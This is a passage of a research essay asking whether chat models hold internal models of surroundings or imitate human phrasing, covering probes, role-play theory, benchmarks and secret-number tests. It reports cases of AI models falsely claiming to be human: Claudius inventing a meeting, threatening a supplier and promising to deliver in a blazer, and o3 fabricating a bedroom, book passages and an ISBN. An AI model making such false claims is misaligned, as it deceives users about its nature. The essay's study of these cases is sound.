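# Do language models keep an internal model of a user's surroundings, or imitate what people say about theirs?

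## What the question asks and what would count as an answer

Large language models are neural networks that developers train on very large collections of text. A chat model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a language model with further training to answer as an assistant in conversation. Users often mention physical places in these conversations. For example, a user might describe a bedroom and ask where a second desk would fit, or mention the noise on the train while asking for help with an email. Chat models also occasionally describe surroundings of their own, such as a laptop or the clothes they are wearing, although they have no laptop or body. Researchers disagree about what produces text like this. The network may build an internal record of the scene and use it to answer, or it may reproduce the way people usually write about their surroundings without any such record.

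This question is a small part of a larger debate over whether language models contain "world models". Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* cites a 2022 survey in which language-processing researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) still treats the debate as central to the field. Rooms are a convenient test case because anyone can write down a room's layout and check it.

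A user might write, "I am at my desk facing the window. The door is behind me, the bookcase on my left, the bed on my right." The user then turns to face the door and asks which side the bed is on. The correct answer is "left", but copying the user's description gives "right". A network would reliably produce the correct answer if it had a scene model, meaning an internal state that records where objects are and that the network uses to answer questions about them.

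### From next words to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the network outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again, so a long answer is produced one token at a time. During pre-training, the network processes real documents, and an optimisation procedure adjusts its parameters to raise the probability of the token that came next. To make a chat model, developers then format text as a dialogue between a user and an assistant and reinforce the replies they prefer. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) distinguish the network from the assistant persona, the character whose lines it writes.

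Inside the network, each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer reads it, computes something from it and from the vectors of earlier tokens, and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. All the numbers that the network computes along the way are its activations. Whatever the network works out about the bedroom has to sit in these numbers, because apart from the text itself it has nowhere else to keep anything. (Many current chat models write out some reasoning before they answer, and then part of the layout may end up on the page in plain words.)

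A probe is a small classifier or regression that a researcher trains to predict a fact from a language model's activations while the model stays frozen. For the bedroom, the researcher would collect activations from thousands of room descriptions, label each with the side the bed is on, train the probe on most of them and test it on the rest. The probe has to be very simple, usually a single linear map, because a powerful one could learn to parse the descriptions itself, and we would then learn nothing about the language model from its success.

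Even a simple probe's accuracy has to be compared with a baseline, the score that simple features of the input text reach without any access to the model. Only the margin above that baseline counts as evidence. In *Language Models as World Models*, a recorded lecture, Andreas (2024) describes probes on small models that had processed instructions for pouring coloured liquids between beakers. The probes recovered the state of a beaker about 75 per cent of the time, but assuming that no beaker ever changes scores 63 per cent.

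Steering means adding a chosen vector to the activations to see how the output changes. Andreas's group took the activations for the name Sundar Pichai, subtracted the vector for working at Google and added the one for working at Apple. The model then wrote about Pichai as someone at Apple. Another edit, meant to move Vladimir Putin to Denmark, failed. But steering can show whether the network uses a piece of information, which a probe can't do because it may find information that the network never uses.

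### Three kinds of surroundings

Stated surroundings are those the user has described in the conversation, like the desk and the bed. The text determines the right answer about them, whether or not it is true. If a user on a beach types the bedroom paragraph, the network computes exactly what it would if the user had typed it in the bedroom.

Inferred surroundings are facts about the user's situation that the model guesses from indirect cues. Someone who complains about the Tube and the rent on their flat is probably in London. A network that records its inferences about the user has a user model. Something similar appeared earlier in a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, where a single neuron tracked whether the review was positive or negative. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) treats that neuron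 as a model of the reviewer's state of mind. The network wrote negative reviews when researchers fixed the neuron's value at zero and positive ones when they fixed it at one.

Invented surroundings are nonexistent rooms, bodies or possessions that a model describes as its own. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary of work by Marks and colleagues, mentions a Claude model that told staff it would deliver snacks in "a navy blue blazer and a red tie". The blazer did not exist, so a tester has no true description to compare the sentence with. The tester can only check whether the invention stays consistent and when the network settled on it.

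Evidence about one kind does not carry over to another. A user model could be excellent at guessing London but hopeless at tracking left and right. A network that puts the bed on the correct side has kept track of a paragraph, but that is no reason to think its activations represented the blazer before it produced the word "blazer". Nor would inventing the blazer at that moment show that the network had failed to track the bed. Novelists invent rooms and still remember where they put the sofa. Mitchell makes the related point that people form world models of imaginary places as well as real ones.

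### Why predicting text might require a room

The best-known argument for an internal model starts from the training task. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) compares the collection of training text to a camera pointed at the world. Things happen, people write about them, and a scraper collects some of the writing that reaches the internet. To predict what the camera will show next, it helps to estimate the state of the world that produced the picture, including parts out of view. So a good predictor would infer the circumstances most likely to have produced the text so far, then use them to predict the next words.

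They then consider an alternative that needs less computation, in which the network models only the author of the text. They find this implausible, at least for larger models, because what people write depends heavily on where they are and what is around them. But modelling the whole world in detail would bring diminishing returns in accuracy, so they guess that the network compromises, simulating "the immediate environment of the text-producing agents at higher fidelity" and more distant things more roughly.

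Andreas reaches a similar conclusion from linguistics. In one tradition of semantics, a sentence is an instruction to update a record of the situation. After "she gave it to him", the record is that he has the thing and she doesn't, although no sentence states either fact. A writer with such a record can tell what may sensibly come next. To show what writing without one might look like, Andreas uses a story that GPT-3 continued in 2020. One character objects to buying Jack a top because he already has one, and GPT-3's continuation was that he will get a top. Andreas acknowledges that newer models handle this story, but he thinks similar errors are not hard to find.

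These ideas have gone by the name "simulator" since 2022. In this view, the network is the simulator, a general rule for continuing any situation that text can describe, and the characters and rooms are what it simulates. The term need only mean that the generated text unfolds roughly as text about a real situation would, without the network having to compute the physics of a bedroom.

All this is reasoning about what would help a predictor, not an observation of what any predictor does. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge this, and their list of rival hypotheses includes a loose collection of heuristics, which can perform well, and a plain model of which token follows which. Quanta Magazine describes a language model, trained by researchers at Harvard and MIT, that gave nearly perfect directions between points in Manhattan without having learned a coherent street map. Its performance collapsed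 when the researchers blocked 1 per cent of the streets at random. A network could likewise do well on ordinary sentences about bedrooms without a coherent model of a bedroom.

Taken at face value, the argument predicts that the same habit that would make a chat model good at inferring a user's surroundings would also lead it to invent some for the assistant. In a reply, the text-producing agent is the assistant persona, which has no physical surroundings. The people who wrote the training text did have rooms, with desks and laptops in them. If the network fills in the surroundings of whoever is writing, there is as much reason to expect it to give the assistant a desk as to work out where the user's bed is.

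### Role-play, and form without meaning

Shanahan and colleagues (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe chat models as playing characters, to avoid treating them as people. A conversation opens with a prompt, usually hidden from the user, that describes a helpful assistant, and the network continues the text as such a character plausibly would. At any moment many characters fit the conversation so far, and each new line narrows the range, so the network is more like an improvising actor than one who has learned a script. They support this with the game of twenty questions, in which a model can reveal a different secret object when the user regenerates its last answer. On this account, a model asked about clothes gives the kind of answer such a character might give, and the colour of the tie need not have been settled beforehand.

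Shanahan and colleagues decline to say whether the characters a model plays have any explicit representation inside the network. Role-play describes behaviour, which could occur with or without an underlying scene model. Their paper also concerns base models, which have had only pre-training, and they call the effect of further training on their metaphor unclear. They reasoned that an agent told it is a language model, and trained on accurate papers about language models, would not play a human or anything else with a body. That expectation has not held up well, since chat models with every opportunity to learn what they are have produced claims about having the blazer and, in the case of OpenAI's o3, a MacBook Pro.

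Marks and colleagues explain this by saying that pre-training gives the network a large stock of characters, many of them human, and that later training refines one of them into the assistant, which keeps some human details. They are unsure how complete this explanation is. It explains why an invented possession is so often an ordinary human one, but not whether the network has an internal model of the blazer or only tends to write about blazers.

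Bender and Koller (2020) make a much more sceptical argument in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, something a speaker can use e to communicate. These intents are about things outside language. A system trained purely on form is given expressions but never intents, so they argue that it has no way to learn which go together, however much text it is trained on.

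Their example is an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded English speakers, learns the statistics of their messages and eventually impersonates one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other castaway sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, it can only reply with stock praise, though she may well accept it. It fails when a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, because it has never connected words like "stick" or "bear" with the things they refer to. Chatbot remarks about a cosy study look a lot like the small talk, since they only have to be coherent as text.

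The bedroom question is harder to classify, because an octopus that has never seen a bed could still answer "left" using only the relations between the words. Bender and Koller accept that a system might learn structures of this general sort from form alone, such as graphs of who did what to whom, but they don't count them as meaning. Finding a complete and accurate scene model in a network would therefore not refute them, since by their definition the network could still fail to understand the word "bed".

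I think Bender and Koller overreach when they argue that an octopus with no grasp of meaning would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and reply to keep passing as a person.

A compact record of where things are, built from text, would do part of that job without the memorising. The strict argument also applies only to systems trained purely on form. Bender and Koller allow that photographs, or signals of whether a message succeeded, could teach some meaning. Developers train chat models on human ratings and often on images too, so the argument does not fully apply to these models.

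### Where the two answers overlap

Training rewards a language model for imitating text, and keeping an internal model of the surroundings is one way to do that, so the two options in the question are not mutually exclusive. Suppose a novel describes a bedroom, and ten pages later a character turns from the window to the door and drops her coat on the furniture to her left. Predicting the word "bed" imitates the novelist, and the dependable way to predict it is to keep track of the room's layout. *From Tokens to States* (2026) makes the strong claim that the world model is in the activations and the tokens are merely the interface. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* accepts that networks can learn this kind of structure, but describes them as often reactive and fragile under small changes.

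To compete, the imitation account therefore has to make a narrower claim, that a language model's descriptions of surroundings reproduce common human phrasing without a scene model behind them. The claim that it does keep an internal model can also be stronger or weaker. Mitchell reports a scale, due to Andreas, that runs from a look-up table through a map and an orrery (a mechanical model of the solar system) to a full simulator. In the bedroom example, a map is enough to find the bed from the desk. Following the user through a turn takes something closer to an orrery, and working out whether the door would still open with the bed pushed against it takes a simulator.

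Li and colleagues give the most usable test of whether a network has such a thing, and their own illustration is a robot vacuum cleaner with a floor plan of a living room. Applied to the bedroom, let w be the real situation, including the turn, and α the act of putting it into words. The first part of the network, f₁, turns those words into activations. Let φ(w) be a simplified floor plan that lists what is ahead of the user, behind, to the left and to the right. The activations contain this floor plan if some simple function g recovers it:

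g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

The function g is a probe. In practice the equation only has to hold approximately, and over many rooms.

That alone is too easy to satisfy, so Li and colleagues add conditions. The internal model must be learned, meaning no equally simple function of the text gives the same floor plan. Recovering "bed on the right" from the original paragraph fails this condition because the information is already in the words. The bed's position after the turn is a better target. The internal model must also be emergent, meaning the floor plan can't simply be read off the output. A probe near the last layer that detects "left" may only be detecting the word the network is about to write.

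A causal model meets a further requirement. If f₂ is the rest of the network, h picks out which side the answer names, and φ₂ works out that side from the floor plan, then for activations z:

h(f₂(z)) = φ₂(g(z))

Changing the floor plan inside the language model's activations should change its answer to match. An internal model may also be local, holding for some inputs and not others. Li and colleagues suspect that a local model is the most anyone can hope to find in a general-purpose system.

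These conditions concern the inside of the network because it could give good answers without having a model. A program can predict every tic-tac-toe position from a big enough table, without anything worth calling a model of the game. Even the bedroom question can be answered with the simple rule that turning round swaps left and right. That rule fails for a quarter turn, because if the user faces the bookcase instead of the door, the bed is behind them.

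| Test on the bedroom | Common phrasing only | Scene model in use |
|---|---|---|
| User turns to face the door; where is the bed? | "Right" by copying, or "left" by the swap rule | "Left" |
| User turns to face the bookcase; where is the bed? | Often "left" or "right" | "Behind" |
| Probe for positions after the turn | About the floor | Clearly above the floor |
| Edit to the bed's position in the activations | No consistent change in the answers | Answers about the bed follow the edit |

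A real network may fit partly in both columns. Li and colleagues point out that a network can combine a genuine world model with brittle shortcuts, as one trained on moves in the board game Othello appears to do. Andreas found cases in which a probe recovered the right fact while the model's written answer was wrong, and cases in which the answer was right and the probe was wrong. So a chat model that puts the bed on the wrong side may have no scene model, or may have one that it failed to use.

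## Recorded cases of chat models describing surroundings they do not have

Arguments about invented surroundings usually start from a transcript in which a chat model mentions its own laptop, jacket or bedroom. Such claims are always false, so it is more useful to know what led to them, including the model's instructions, the messages it could see and how many less striking answers someone discarded. The best-known cases date from 2025 and 2026, and this context is much better documented for some than for others.

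### The shopkeeper in a blue blazer

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, helped set up the shop and sent people to restock the fridge. Staff nicknamed the model Claudius. It could search the web, message customers on Slack and keep notes. It needed the notes because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once.

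Anthropic published part of the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation. The excerpt describes the model as "a digital agent" that can have humans at Andon Labs do physical work for it. But it also makes the model the owner of a vending machine and gives it a "home office" with an address. So the model had a correct description of what it was, but also a role that normally belongs to someone with a body.

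On the afternoon of 31 March 2025, the model Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with Sarah at Andon Labs, though no such person existed. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find other restocking services. That night it claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' fictional address, in person to sign the original contract. The next morning it promised to make a delivery in person, wearing a blue blazer and red tie.

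When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, Claudius tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security team. It stopped claiming to be a person only after it noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes described a meeting, which also never happened, in which security staff explained that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode but acknowledges that parts of the set-up were deceptive. For example, Claudius's instructions said it was using email when it was using Slack.

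Most of the details are familiar from other writing. Evergreen Terrace is one of the best-known addresses in American fiction, and a blazer and tie is a predictable outfit for a shopkeeper making a special delivery. A network with no scene model could also have kept the story going through a night and a morning by rereading the earlier messages and the saved notes, so the story's length doesn't show that the network had an internal record of its imaginary life.

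### A MacBook, a nightstand and some wrong ISBNs

In 2025 Transluce, a non-profit research lab, tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The model said that it had timed code on its own 2021 MacBook Pro, and Transluce counted 71 transcripts with a claim of this kind. The claim was therefore not a one-off, but calculating how often it occurs would also require the number of conversations in which it could have come up. Programmers who post running times usually name the machine they used, which makes it less surprising that a model inventing a running time would also invent a computer.

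Another o3 case comes from Cyborgism, a Discord server where people and chat models from several companies talk in group channels. Most models there have minimal system prompts and see only the last 500 messages, according to *Should AIs have a right to their ancestral humanity?*, an account by one of the server's members. Software sometimes triggers a model at random, so a model can join a conversation without seeing any earlier messages of its own.

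In this conversation o3 had been insisting that AI systems cannot feel anything. When Claude Opus 4 asked why it seemed so impassioned, o3 began to answer as a human safety researcher named Owen who had had a difficult childhood. Participants asked how sure it was that it was human, and it put the probability at 99.97 per cent, with the rest covering possibilities such as being a brain in a vat.

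As evidence, o3 mentioned the warmth of a laptop on its palms and offered to read from the book on its nightstand, supposedly a battered paperback of Ted Chiang's *Exhalation* with its spine creased at "The Lifecycle of Software Objects". It then supplied passages and an ISBN. The numbers it gave were wrong, and o3 lowered its confidence to 99.9 per cent.

The ISBN has almost no bearing on whether the network had a scene model. A correct number would have shown that o3 had memorised something printed on many bookshop pages, and a novelist who had pictured the nightstand in detail would probably get the ISBN wrong too. The choice of book is more informative. "The Lifecycle of Software Objects" is about people who raise digital creatures, and the participants were arguing about whether AI systems have feelings, so o3 probably chose the book because of the topic of conversation.

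Claude Sonnet 3.7 claimed to be human on the same server at least twice. The first time, a user was pressing Grok, xAI's chat model, to accept a vulgar nickname when a random trigger brought Sonnet in. Sonnet announced that it had a secret, said it was a person pretending to be Claude, and kept up the claim for about a hundred messages. In new continuations generated later from the announcement, several of the secrets again involved a human posing as an AI.

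The user who had been pressing Grok later commented that this pressure probably made Sonnet so stubborn. This is plausible because the messages Sonnet could see were about someone forcing an identity on another participant, and a model continuing that conversation could take the role of the participant who resists, whichever identity it was defending. The same user also pretended to know the human behind the account and posted AI-generated pictures of them, which Sonnet dismissed as stock photos.

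### What vivid detail is worth

The creased spine could have come from a scene model of a bedroom, if o3 had one, and details like it make people suspect that it did. But we would also expect such a detail if o3 were imitating what people say, because people who write about their favourite paperbacks often mention that they are battered.

Bayes' rule makes the problem easier to see. If D is the vivid description, then

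odds of a scene model after D = odds before D × P(D | scene model) / P(D | imitation)

If a network with a scene model would give a description this vivid 60 per cent of the time, and one without it 50 per cent, the likelihood ratio is 1.2. Someone who began at even odds should then be only about 55 per cent confident that the network has a scene model, so the description is weak evidence. Another vivid detail of the same sort may add even less, since a network that has started to write vividly will tend to continue.

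Details that constrain one another are better evidence of an internal model. If o3 had put the nightstand to the left of the bed and the window opposite, participants could have asked what Owen would see after rolling over. Instead, they asked it to prove that it was human, which encouraged more vivid details but not a description of the room's layout.

### The phantom-body hypothesis

*Should AIs have a right to their ancestral humanity?* proposes that these claims are more than a matter of phrasing. It starts from research showing that small networks trained only on lists of Othello or chess moves build an internal record of the board, including which pieces belong to which side. The author suggests that a much larger network trained on human writing may build a model of human bodies and emotions in the same way. Since the board-game networks track their own side as well as the opponent's,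 the larger network might also track a human-like state for whoever "I" refers to, which would be the phantom body.

Developers then train the model to deny that it has feelings or sensations. The author compares this to training a network on an 8×8 Othello board and then teaching it to play only inside a 6×6 area. The network might still represent the outer squares, although normal games never use them. On this hypothesis, some conversations still activate the human material. If a model has firmly learned that no AI can feel amusement, but is writing as someone amused, the only consistent conclusion is that it is not an AI.

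As support, the author asked nearly a dozen models how connected they felt, from 1 to 10, "to the idea of a phantom body within your weights". GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Haiku 3.5 mostly answered between 6 and 8. Sonnet 3.7 and o3 mostly answered below 5, and Sonnet 3.7 often gave 0, which isn't on the scale. These two models, which had insisted they were human, were also unusually firm in denying any connection to a body. The author took several samples in fresh conversations on the server, and reports that the numbers change under other system prompts but the gap mostly remains.

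If we generously assume that these were the two lowest scorers out of twelve, two models picked at random would have a 1 in 66 chance of taking the bottom two places. But the author did not count human claims from the other models, and Sonnet 3.7 and o3 were discussed because their claims were so dramatic. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, which the author counts among the high scorers, had a long conversation comparing the books they had bought while drunk at 3 a.m. The author treats this separately because those models acknowledged that they were pretending, which is a reasonable distinction but one made after seeing the transcripts.

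This pattern gives the hypothesis little support, because the opposite pattern could also have been counted in its favor. If Sonnet 3.7 and o3 had given the highest ratings, it would have been natural to conclude that their phantom bodies were the strongest and so the most likely to surface.

It is doubtful, too, that the ratings measure anything about the weights. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports nine evaluations in which models' descriptions of their own behaviour were mostly descriptions of AI assistants in general. Asking in the first person did not make the answers more specific to the model, but it did make them more flattering. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) shows how far such answers depend on the prompt. After instructions to attend to its own processing, Gemini 2.0 Flash described a faint hum and a sensation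 of compression. Without them it gave the standard denial. A 0 from Sonnet 3.7 may therefore record how thoroughly its training covered questions like this one. (The author also cites early reports that suppressing features linked to deception makes models more likely to affirm experience.)

The Othello analogy is also weaker for surroundings that the chat doesn't describe. A list of moves determines the position of every piece, and a network needs those positions to predict legal moves, but nothing in a chat determines what is on the assistant's nightstand. The analogy works better for stated surroundings. The 6×6 board is only a thought experiment, though a small lab could run it by restricting a trained network to the inner squares and then probing for the outer ones. Finding them would show that later training can leave old representations in place, which is the more plausible half of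 the hypothesis.

A simpler explanation is that the model occasionally drops the assistant persona and writes as an ordinary human narrator. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) examined Pythia-410M, which has only pre-training. Across 42,500 continuations, it wrote in the first person as an AI 62 times, or 0.15 per cent. When Pythia models did write as an AI, about three quarters of the cases came from prompts for a story about a chatbot. Pythia-410M is tiny by current standards, and failing to speak as an AI is not the same as claiming to have a bedroom. Still, the result suggests that "I" in raw training text almost never means a machine, so a model that slips would tend to write as a person with a body and belongings.

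### When Claude Opus 5 wrote as the user

A different kind of case appeared in the summer of 2026, when users discovered that the newly released Claude Opus 5 sometimes continued unfinished prompts. The earliest known write-up is from 28 July. Luke Nicholls, a doctoral student who studies AI-associated delusions, tried the prompt "see the below —" and generated several hundred responses over the following days. In *What Claude saw below*, Nicholls reports that Claude sensibly pointed out in the first response that nothing had arrived, and that the second response was a biography of his late father.

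Later responses included a rejection letter for a study that Nicholls never ran, and many messages written as if by Nicholls. In one, the narrator had been awake for 31 hours and believed that a paper on chatbots was diagnosing its own author. The most disturbing message described an intentional overdose while the narrator's partner slept in the same bed. Partway through, the text switched to Claude's voice and urged the narrator to wake someone or call an ambulance.

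The facts in these responses were often right, which Claude's memory feature can explain. Nicholls had it switched on, and it inserts a summary of earlier conversations into the text that the network processes. That text already included the family background and the paper. The invented messages didn't sound like Nicholls, presumably because the memory contained summaries but no samples of Nicholls's writing. Some users thought they were seeing other people's private prompts. Nicholls considers this very unlikely, since the messages used phrases typical of Claude and personal details from Nicholls's life.

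These outputs are hard to classify as stated, inferred or invented surroundings, because the paper was real but the bed was made up and belonged to the user, not the assistant. They are consistent with Hubinger and colleagues' argument that a predictor fills in the situation of whoever is writing. The prompt looked like half of a user's message, so the network made up a user and, at least once, a bedroom. Imitation explains the outputs equally well, because user messages are a very common genre in chat models' training data.

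With several hundred samples, the contradictions become obvious. One response declared that Claude was certainly conscious, and another response to the same prompt called it an empty room. Someone who saw only the first might have taken it as testimony. Nicholls shared these outputs partly because they were enjoyable to read and gives no count for any theme, so the published examples show the range of responses but not which were typical. The trick stopped working reliably on Opus 5 after 2 August.

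Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) counted a similar failure in *EUDAIMONIA*, a benchmark of social behaviour in chat models. They flagged replies that continued the user's text instead of answering it, which occurred in 3.5 per cent of checks on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and under 1 per cent for every other model. Their prompts were ordinary chat messages, most of which did not end with a dash.

### How often it happens

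Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) introduced an earlier benchmark, AnthroBench, in *Multi-turn evaluation of anthropomorphic behaviours in large language models*. The behaviours it measures include claims to a body, physical movement and sensory input. Its questions invite such claims, for example by asking what the model enjoyed doing as a child. The team ran 960 five-turn conversations with each of four models from 2024. Claims of embodiment were the rarest of the four categories of behaviour with every version of the simulated user they tried, but one such claim made further human-like claims more likely in the next reply. For nine of the 14 behaviours measured, at least half of the instances first appeared after the opening turn, so single-question tests would miss many of them.

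Figures for newer models depend heavily on the conversation. Chen (2026), in *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning*, measured how often a reasoning model invented a past for itself. The first attempt found almost no cases, because the simulated users were pressing the model to let them rely on it. When Chen had them share a personal experience and ask for a response in kind, the model invented autobiographical details on about 40 per cent of turns, including pets, a recent breakup and a working-class childhood. An instruction that ruled out having a past almost eliminated this, while an unrelated instruction did not.

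Huang and colleagues measured something closer to claims about surroundings, a category they call "fabricated personal information", which includes claims to have a body, a home, daily routines and the like. They tested 26 models on 969 opening messages, some taken from real ChatGPT conversations and others rewritten from them. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, had the lowest rate in this category.

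| Source | Model | Conversation | Rate of invented personal details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | A reasoning model | User presses for reliance | About 0 |
| Chen | Same | User invites the model to share in return | About 40% of turns |
| Chen | Same | As above, plain assistant prompt | 22% |
| Chen | Same | As above, instruction that rules out a past | 1% |
| Huang and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | Selected opening messages | 4.9% of checks; 5.9% with the largest reasoning budget |
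| Huang and colleagues | Worst of 26 models | Selected opening messages | Over 50% of checks |

An ordinary user would see different rates from those Huang and colleagues report. They kept a check only if an older model had already failed it, which pushes the rates up. But they judged only the first reply in this test, so it would miss claims that come much later, as those in the Discord cases did. For this category, their automated judge agreed with human annotators 97.5 per cent of the time. Prompt wording affected the results more than the judge's errors did. When they paraphrased prompts without changing the meaning, the verdict on fabricated personal information flipped in 9 of 36 comparisons.

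These results also bear on the phantom-body hypothesis, which predicts trouble when developers press models harder to deny being human. In Chen's test, a flat prohibition nearly eliminated the invented past. Huang and colleagues think targeted training also works on fabrication, because the gap between models is so wide. Opus 5.5 was the best at not inventing a life, but when a user seemed to take it for a person, it failed to disclose that it was an AI 16.3 percentage points more often than Opus 4.7 did. Neither test recreates the conditions under which the hypothesis predicts trouble, which are hundreds of messages of people arguing with a model about what it is.

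### Recording a case

A useful record lets someone else rerun the conversation. If a chat model says it is writing from a desk by the window, the record should include the whole conversation up to that point, since an earlier message may have mentioned a desk. It should also include the exact model version, the date, the full system prompt, and any saved memory or note-taking tools. The date and system prompt matter because OpenAI later told o3 in its instructions that it was not human and had no physical form, so the same question could produce a different answer a few months apart. Saved memory and note-taking tools matter because both add text to the model's input that a screenshot doesn't show.

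| | Claudius in the shop | o3 as "Owen" | Opus 5 and the unfinished prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Excerpt published | Minimal for most models on the server | Claude's own interface, with saved memory |
| Context | Weeks of trading, plus notes | Up to 500 group messages | A few words, plus the memory summary |
| Samples | One run | One conversation, with a similar claim in another | Several hundred |
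| Why people reported it | Strange episode in a longer trial | Participants noticed it | Nicholls found the outputs interesting |
| Stock or borrowed details | Simpsons address, blazer and tie | Warm laptop, book on the topic under discussion | Family history, current research |

The last row takes some judgement. A detail is borrowed if it appears in the context or follows from the topic, and stock if many people would have supplied it without any context. A tester can get a rough idea of which details are stock by asking a few colleagues to complete "the book on my nightstand is". Crossing out both kinds often leaves very little, and in Owen's case it may leave only the crease in the spine.

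The number of samples matters most when a claim is rare. At the 4.9 per cent rate that Huang and colleagues found for Opus 4.6, a tester who collects 20 independent replies has a 37 per cent chance of seeing no claim. If none of *n* replies contains the claim, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95 per cent confidence, so 50 replies without it rule out only rates above roughly 6 per cent. Conversely, a claim that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would still produce a hundred striking screenshots from a million conversations.

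## Testing whether an invented room exists before it is described

A tester with a complete record of a case can rerun the model several times from just before a detail appeared, such as the title of the book on o3's nightstand. If the network had already selected a book, most reruns should name the same one. If each rerun names a different book, the network selected a title only when it reached that point in the sentence. Most experiments of this kind use a secret number or word instead of a room because the answers are easier to score.

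### Twenty questions

In twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* argues that when a chat model has to think of the object, it doesn't pick one and only makes each answer fit the previous ones. That is why regenerating its final answer sometimes reveals a different object.

*Demystifying the oracle* (2026) describes a web version of Twenty Questions for teaching students that a language model does not look up facts in an internal database. It borrows a comparison from the physicist John Archibald Wheeler, who described a variant in which nobody chooses an object and the questions gradually determine one.

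The argument's weak point is the word "sometimes", because a model that changed its object in one game out of fifty would be very different from one that changed it in most games. Later experiments have tried to measure how often this happens.

### Holding a number or a word

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. Each conversation told the model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10, supplied a reply saying that it had done so, and then asked whether it was one particular number. They ran 200 conversations for each number. A player with a fixed number says "yes" to that number and to no other, so the rates of "yes" should add up to 1:

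P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1

Seven models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, scored 0 because they never answered "yes". The models that did answer "yes" mostly did so for 7, a number people also tend to pick. One version of GPT-4o scored 1.085, close to the correct total. But it scored 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20, so the first score looks like a coincidence.

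These totals don't reliably show whether a model had a number. Any single guess is wrong nine times out of ten, so a model might answer "no" by default, and a model that had a number but answered "no" to it would also score 0. A model without a number could still reach a total of 1 by answering "yes" to every number a tenth of the time. Asking "Which number?" avoids both problems.

The same team also tested a longer game, with up to 250 questions such as whether the secret object was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o finished 13.5 per cent of 200 games without contradicting itself, and GPT-4o mini finished none. The team attributed the contradictions to the lack of a fixed object. But when they told GPT-4o the object at every step and gave it the correct rankings, it still finished only 27.5 per cent of games without contradicting itself. Many of the contradictions must therefore have come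 from bad comparisons. Similarly, a chat model that contradicts itself about its room after an hour of questions may only have lost track of its earlier answers.

In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) had four open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) host 50 games of Hangman each. To avoid long games, they copied each conversation into several branches after four turns. In one branch, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether the word was a particular candidate, either the revealed word or another that fitted the letters so far. A model passed if it said yes to the revealed word and no to the rest.

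When the models had only the visible conversation, they passed between 2 and 12 per cent of games. GPT-OSS 120B often said yes to several words. The smaller GPT-OSS 20B tended to say no to all of them, including the one it had just revealed in another branch. Medical students sometimes practise diagnosis on a chat model that plays a patient, and pass rates for the same test on that task were 2 to 26 per cent.

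### Why identical text rules out a private choice

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) explains why better models will not necessarily do better at this. A network's activations depend only on the tokens it has processed. Suppose a hundred conversations all contain the same instruction to choose a number secretly and the same reply, "DONE". The network is in the same state in all of them, so it can't have chosen 3 in some and 8 in others. If it later reports different numbers, the difference arose when software sampled the final answer.

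Shkolnikov tested this on two 2026 models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, with ten numbered options. After the instruction to choose secretly, the models' answers were spread over the ten options. Their answers were much more consistent when the choice was written in the text. When the prompt said that the secret choice was option 8, the model put about 99.9 per cent of its probability on option 8. When Shkolnikov sampled a choice from the model and added it to the conversation, the model gave the same option in about 99 per cent of branches.

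The experiment also changes how to read an earlier result. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, had models secretly select a target, questioned them about it at different turns, and concluded that the target shifts during the game. Shkolnikov found similar shifts when the model had only been told to choose, because it had not settled on a target, and almost none when the prompt supplied one.

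Shkolnikov's argument rules out a choice that varies between runs of the same text, but not one that is the same in every run. Baldelli and colleagues offer a proof that a model limited to the visible conversation cannot both keep a word secret and guarantee answers consistent with it. If two words fit the conversation so far, some question has a different correct answer for each, but the model has only one set of probabilities for its reply. This assumes that either word could have been the secret. The proof therefore doesn't cover a model that always plays "planet", which can answer consistently while the player still can't tell which word it is.

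That exception matters because models do produce some words more often than others. The most common choice was "planet" for GPT-OSS 120B, "python" for GPT-OSS 20B and "apple" for Qwen3 235B. An invented room could work the same way, with an oak desk every time anyone asks. Anyone who only measured how often the answers agree would mistake this habit for a commitment to a particular room.

### Running the test on a room

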